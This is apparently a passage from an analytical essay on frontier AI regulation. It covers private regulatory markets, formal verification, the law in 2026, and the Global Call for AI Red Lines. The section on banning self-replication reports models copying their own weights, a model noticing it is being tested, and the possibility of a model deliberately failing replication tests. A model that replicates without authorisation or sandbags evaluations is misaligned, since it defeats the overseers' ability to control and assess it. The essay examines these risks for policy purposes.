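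*Regulatory Markets*, by Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that private regulators write the rules. The government would set an outcome, for instance that a model must not make it easier to develop a biological weapon than existing tools do. Licensed firms would compete to turn that outcome into tests and requirements, and each developer would choose a firm and follow its rules. This would bring in expertise that governments lack, but it would also let developers shop for a lenient regulator. The government is supposed to prevent that by withdrawing the licence of any firm whose methods miss the outcome. That could work for frequent harms such as biased hiring, but with a rare catastrophe, the government might have no clear sign that a firm was too lenient until the catastrophe happened.

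### Can anyone verify a language model?

Formal verification is the most ambitious of the five instruments. It would give the regulator a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried.

Such proofs are possible for small networks. Suppose a network with two artificial neurons controls a valve. It takes one sensor reading, *x*, between 0 and 1. The first neuron computes max(0, 2*x* − 1), the second computes max(0, 1 − *x*), and the valve opens by the sum of the two. The manufacturer must prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5.

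A quick method bounds each neuron separately. Neither can exceed 1, so the sum cannot exceed 2, but that bound is too loose to prove the valve safe. A finer method splits the problem at *x* = 0.5. Below 0.5, the first neuron gives zero, so the sum is 1 − *x*. At 0.5 and above, the sum is (2*x* − 1) + (1 − *x*) = *x*. Both are at most 1, so the valve is safe for every reading, including the infinitely many that nobody tested.

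Each neuron can be on or off, so a network with *n* neurons can have up to 2ⁿ cases to check. For 300 neurons, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good software can rule out most cases without examining them. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of networks of that size that were built to help aircraft avoid collisions, but frontier models have millions of neurons.

Faster computers and better provers may help with the size, but not with the specification. A proof needs a claim about numbers, such as "the valve opens by no more than 1.5", and nobody knows how to write "the model does not help terrorists" in that form.

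One way round this is to verify what a system does without inspecting its internals. *FormalJudge* (2026) does this for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. It breaks a person's intentions into smaller constraints and checks them with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. This is attractive because the guarantee doesn't depend on trusting the agent. The method works well for a rule such as "spend no more than $500" but not for "don't deceive the customer", because somebody must first translate that rule into logic, and the proof is only as reliable as the translation.

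Verification of this kind is a form of containment. It can prove limits on some of an opaque model's actions, but it cannot show that the model is safe. Russell wants far more than this. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he said that people can keep control only if AI systems are provably beneficial, with formal mathematical guarantees. A law that demanded such guarantees today would effectively ban frontier models. The article separates containing present models from researching better ones, which suggests that it treats full verification as a later goal.

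### The law at the end of 2026

None of the three jurisdictions below licenses frontier models or requires formal verification of them. The entries for the European Union and California describe the laws as enacted: the EU's AI Act of 2024, California's SB 53 of 2025 on frontier models, and its AB 2013 of 2024 on training data.

| Instrument | European Union | United States (federal) | California |
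|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated authority | Largely, for general-purpose models, in the European Commission's AI Office | No | No |
| Licensing | No, but developers must notify the Commission of the largest models | No | No |
| Disclosure | Yes, to the AI Office on request, with a public summary of training data | Voluntary sharing of models | Yes, of safety plans, model reports and summaries of training data |
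| Formal verification | No | No | No |
| Rapid intervention | Yes, the Commission can have a model restricted or recalled | No dedicated power | Incident reports, but no power of recall |

The EU comes closest to the article's list. Developers of the largest models must test them and report serious incidents. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which include the power to halt a model, date from August 2026. But the EU does not require a licence, so a developer can release a model without waiting for approval.

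California relies on disclosure by large developers, who must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state has no kill switch, and these deadlines would be too long for most uses of one.

The federal government has moved away from compulsory rules. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to tell the government about very large training runs and share safety test results, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. According to the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, a December 2025 order sought to override state AI laws, and a June 2026 order created a voluntary scheme for sharing frontier models with federal evaluators. The June order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. A later president could revoke that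 order, but a licensing agency would almost certainly need an act of Congress, because the Supreme Court expects rules of such economic importance to have clear congressional authority.

That same month, Russell called in The Guardian for licensing and minimum safety standards before companies build or release frontier systems, according to AI Brief's *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster* (2026). The column, which he wrote under his own name, shows that one of the article's three authors still held its position on licensing two years later.

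## International coordination and red lines

A developer that cannot get a licence in one country may be able to move to another, so national licensing works best when governments coordinate. Nitzberg proposed international rules in *Solomon's Code*, the 2018 book he wrote with Olaf Groth, well before he argued for licensing. By 2025 he was helping to organise a campaign for a binding agreement between governments.

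### A charter and a congress

Groth and Nitzberg call for a "Digital Magna Carta" that would define human freedoms in the age of AI, according to a blog's summary of the book, *Solomon's Code by Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg* (2019). They also discuss "a global governance institution with a mutually accepted verification and enforcement capacity". They look for lessons in the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, the Paris Agreement on climate change, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme for companies.

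Their final recommendation sounds softer. The institution they propose would align itself with bodies such as the United Nations, and its legitimacy would come from including many groups and issuing good standards. This leaves enforcement unclear. OPCW inspectors can enter a chemical plant because its government has signed a treaty that lets them in, and good standards alone would not give them that access.

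*Rules for Robots*, a companion article by Groth, Nitzberg and Esposito, proposes a central team to track AI developments around the world and a public congress to discuss them and negotiate rules. Governments, companies, universities and non-governmental organisations would take part, partly online to keep costs down. The agenda would include whether people may opt out of AI, how to prevent its harmful use in elections, and what kind of permanent institution to build.

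Groth and colleagues thought the Bretton Woods institutions, such as the World Bank, were a poor model because they could not give countries like China, India, Russia and Nigeria enough of a voice. They feared that countries would otherwise form rival clubs. But they don't explain how their proposed congress would vote, or what would happen to a country that ignored it. A shorter version in Our World, *A New Charter of Rights for the Global AI Revolution*, adds that participants would have to put innovation, openness and equity above sovereignty and national interests, which few governments have ever agreed to do.

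The book also raised milder concerns than Nitzberg's later statements did. Publishers Weekly called it "refreshingly calm" and free of doomsday theorising. A bookshop reprints that review for the reissue, Groth and Nitzberg's *The AI Generation*.

### The association's call and the Singapore Consensus

In February 2025 IASEAI, the association Nitzberg has led as interim director, ended its first conference, in Paris, with a ten-point call to action. Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025), written by an attendee, describes it as a list of priorities for policymakers, researchers and industry leaders. The association released it just before governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit. Many speakers at the conference had warned that AI was advancing faster than the government frameworks meant to limit its risks. Nitzberg presumably shares the association's broad aims, but the call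 to action doesn't show that he wrote or approved any particular point.

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (Song, Xue et al., 2025) lists Nitzberg as an individual contributor and notes that contributors do not necessarily speak for their organisations. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to discuss a draft by a planning committee that included Russell, Bengio and Tegmark. The participants commented on it in person and in writing over several rounds. Nitzberg therefore had a chance to influence the text, but nobody outside the process can tell which sentences, if any, are his.

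The document, written for scientists and policymakers, covers research on assessing AI's risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. It leaves out policy research, so it is not evidence of Nitzberg's views on licences, pauses or treaties. Song and colleagues list technical "red lines" as a subject that needs more work, and they warn that current tests cannot show that a system lacks a given harmful ability.

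They also argue that rivals have a reason to cooperate on safety, because an accident anywhere damages everyone. Boeing and Airbus compete to sell aircraft but share safety information, and AI developers could do the same with some safety research. Such sharing is plausible for incident reports and testing standards, but harder for methods of drawing out a model's dangerous abilities, which Song and colleagues admit could be sensitive to share.

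Nitzberg contributed again the following year, this time listed under both CHAI and IASEAI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) includes a priority that resembles his 2019 proposal: researchers would study how AI affects people's mental health in everyday use, and developers would widen access in careful stages, much as drug companies do. The paper has more than 100 contributors, so there is no way to know whether he suggested this priority.

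### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines began on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. It asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Gillian Hadfield, who proposed the registry of frontier models. European lawmakers also joined, as Armangau (2025) reported in *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders*.

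Nitzberg signed the call in his own name, and the campaign's website labels him "Organizer". According to Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), CHAI developed the call with the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. The two lead organisers were Segerie, who directs CeSIA, and Niki Iliadis of The Future Society.

This makes the call much better evidence of Nitzberg's views than the pause letter, which he apparently saw only when it was finished. He clearly wants an enforceable international agreement. The campaign's FAQ is weaker evidence, since the organisers warn that it may not reflect every signatory's views, and nobody has published what Nitzberg contributed.

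The call goes further than his 2023 article with Zysman, in which they hoped only that different national systems could work together. The two positions are compatible as long as there are few red lines. The organisers describe them as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", which would leave most regulation to national governments.

It is unconfirmed whether Nitzberg signed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence or the 2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support. According to Energy Daily, the Pro-Human AI Declaration's backers range from the American Federation of Teachers to the conservative commentator Glenn Beck.

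### How a red line differs from a pause and a licence

Suppose a lab plans a training run ten times larger than any before it. Under a pause, the lab has to wait, even if the model would be harmless. Under a licensing law, it applies to a regulator, which may approve the run if the evidence is good enough. Under a red line, the lab can train a model of any size without waiting or getting permission, as long as the model does not do any of the forbidden things. No benefit, however large, can justify an exception.

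In practice these measures overlap. The organisers expect governments to enforce red lines partly by licensing advanced systems, which Nitzberg and his co-authors proposed in 2024. A red line can also lead to a pause. If it forbids an ability, and nobody can tell before training whether the model will have it, a cautious government would have to stop the training run until there is a way to tell.

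The organisers give examples of red lines but do not endorse any particular one. Some concern what people do with AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons or using it for social scoring. Others concern what the system itself can do, such as helping someone develop a weapon of mass destruction. Another example is a ban on weapons that kill without meaningful human control. Nitzberg had already said in his December 2021 interview that he wanted a hard line on fully autonomous lethal weapons.

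### What a ban on self-replication would take

Another example would prohibit AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The worry about replication is that people cannot shut down a copy if they don't know where it is running.

A treaty would first have to define a copy. An AI agent consists of a model's weights (the numbers set in training) and the software that lets the model act. If an agent copies only the software, and the software still calls the developer's servers, the developer can stop the copy by cutting off access, but this doesn't work if the agent copies the weights to another machine. "Authorization" is just as difficult to define. An owner might tell an agent to keep a website online whatever happens, and the agent might rent a second server and install itself there. The owner never approved the copy but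 gave an instruction that led to it.

Under a loose definition, AI had crossed this red line before the campaign began. In December 2024, Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two openly available models, from Meta and Alibaba, had made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, respectively. The models already had access to their own weights, so they did not have to extract them from a guarded server. The organisers are worried about AI that can replicate and spread across the internet, which is harder. They cite a forecast with a median date of 2027 for this capability.

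A workable rule might therefore forbid a system from getting its weights running on a computer outside its operator's control unless a named person approves that copy. This would cover only half of the organisers' example. The other half, "significantly improving themselves", would need its own definition now that developers use AI in their research.

Evaluators could test for replication by building a sealed network with imitation cloud servers, a small budget and the model's weights behind ordinary security, then telling the agent to escape. Bengio and colleagues want evaluation reports to state the version of the system, its environment and the criteria for success, because each can change the result.

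If the agent fails all 100 attempts, the test still cannot confidently rule out a true success rate just under 3%, because an agent with a 3% rate would have about a 5% chance of failing every time. If a million agents later tried the same thing under the same conditions, nearly 30,000 could succeed.

The model might also fail the test on purpose. Bengio and colleagues describe an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, a testing organisation. The model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo could not treat its good behaviour as reliable evidence of alignment. A test like this can show that a system has crossed the line, but not that it hasn't. The treaty would therefore have to specify who has the burden of proof. Perhaps no frontier model would pass if developers had to prove that their models cannot replicate, but a model that hides the ability would pass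 if inspectors had to prove that it can.

The organisers propose enforcing the red lines through a treaty, national laws with severe penalties, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new body's inspectors would need to examine models without being able to steal them. Bengio and colleagues describe a "double-blind" arrangement in which evaluators never have direct access to the model's parameters and developers never learn exactly which tests the evaluators ran. They also want research on hardware that would let companies, or even states, prove they are keeping a commitment without revealing trade secrets.

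The nuclear comparison is limited because IAEA inspectors can measure a country's uranium and notice if some is missing, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place. Open models, which anyone can download, add to the problem, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that they are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. Inspecting the leading companies could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but once open models had it, inspectors would have to find every computer on which somebody might run one.

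### Vague lines and rival powers

The obvious complaint about the campaign is that it demands red lines without naming any. The organisers reply that scientists and diplomats must work out the definitions, and that companies have already begun. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, says that it will halt development of a model with critical hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. The organisers also report that the same six risks came up independently at every workshop they held:

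- biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive hacking
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

Agreeing on topics is easier than agreeing on specific limits. A government can put mass manipulation on the list without accepting any limit on its own propaganda. The vagueness probably helped the campaign collect signatures from people who would disagree about the details, but a court or an inspector could not enforce a red line that only names a topic.

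The organisers address rivalry between the great powers by citing Cold War treaties, including the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975. That convention shows that enemies can sign the same treaty, but it is a bad precedent for an enforceable one because it has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining it. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better example because the OPCW verifies compliance and has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. However, governments took over a decade to negotiate it, far longer than the fifteen months the campaign gave them to reach an agreement.

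The organisers also argue that smaller countries can go first, as they did with the 1997 treaty banning landmines, which the largest military powers refused to join. A country that gives up landmines makes its own fields safer whatever its neighbours do. Frontier AI is different because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. A treaty without those two countries would not cover most of the systems it was meant to control, though it could still restrict what companies sell in member countries.

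The United States and China agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. That was probably an easy promise, since neither seems to have wanted to give AI that control. Their presidents discussed AI guardrails at a summit in 2026, and that September the two countries were planning a dialogue, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026). A dialogue is far short of a treaty, but it could at least establish whether there is any red line both would accept.

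### Progress toward the 2026 deadline

The signatories had demanded an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026, but the organisers' timetable only had treaty talks starting by then. The organisers hoped that governments would endorse some initial red lines at India's AI summit in February 2026 and refine them at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. They hoped that by the end of the year, either the UN General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing countries would launch them.

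The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, held in London, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries. AI Safety Connect says it co-hosted an event with IASEAI in New Delhi on 18 February that included a workshop on red lines. Forbes reported in *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* that IASEAI's second conference, at UNESCO House in Paris, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries. The organisers count the conference among the events that advanced their campaign.

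The United States sent no meaningful delegation to the Paris conference, according to The Gentle Light's *AI safety in Paris raised questions about global governance*. This is weak evidence because it is a second-hand summary of a press article, and "no meaningful delegation" could mean that the US sent no one or only a few junior officials. The claim does fit Washington's general approach, which Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI* describes as relying on executive power and corporate plans, with no treaty.

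In July 2026, the same month the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization with 28 other countries. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* interprets China's plans as an attempt to build an alternative structure for governing AI. This looks much like the rival clubs that Groth, Nitzberg and Esposito feared.

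The nearest thing to an agreement came in November, when the French presidency published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) on the 9th and the Dutch foreign ministry published the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) on the 10th. Both texts open with the same words. The declaration acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the Paris Call and promised shutdown mechanisms.

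That promise comes close to one of the organisers' examples, a ban on systems that people cannot immediately turn off if they lose control of them. But the promise was voluntary, and CeSIA, which had led the campaign for red lines, complained that the Paris Call lacked means of enforcement. By early December, governments had not reached the agreement that Nitzberg and the other organisers wanted, and with less than four weeks left they were almost certain to miss the deadline.
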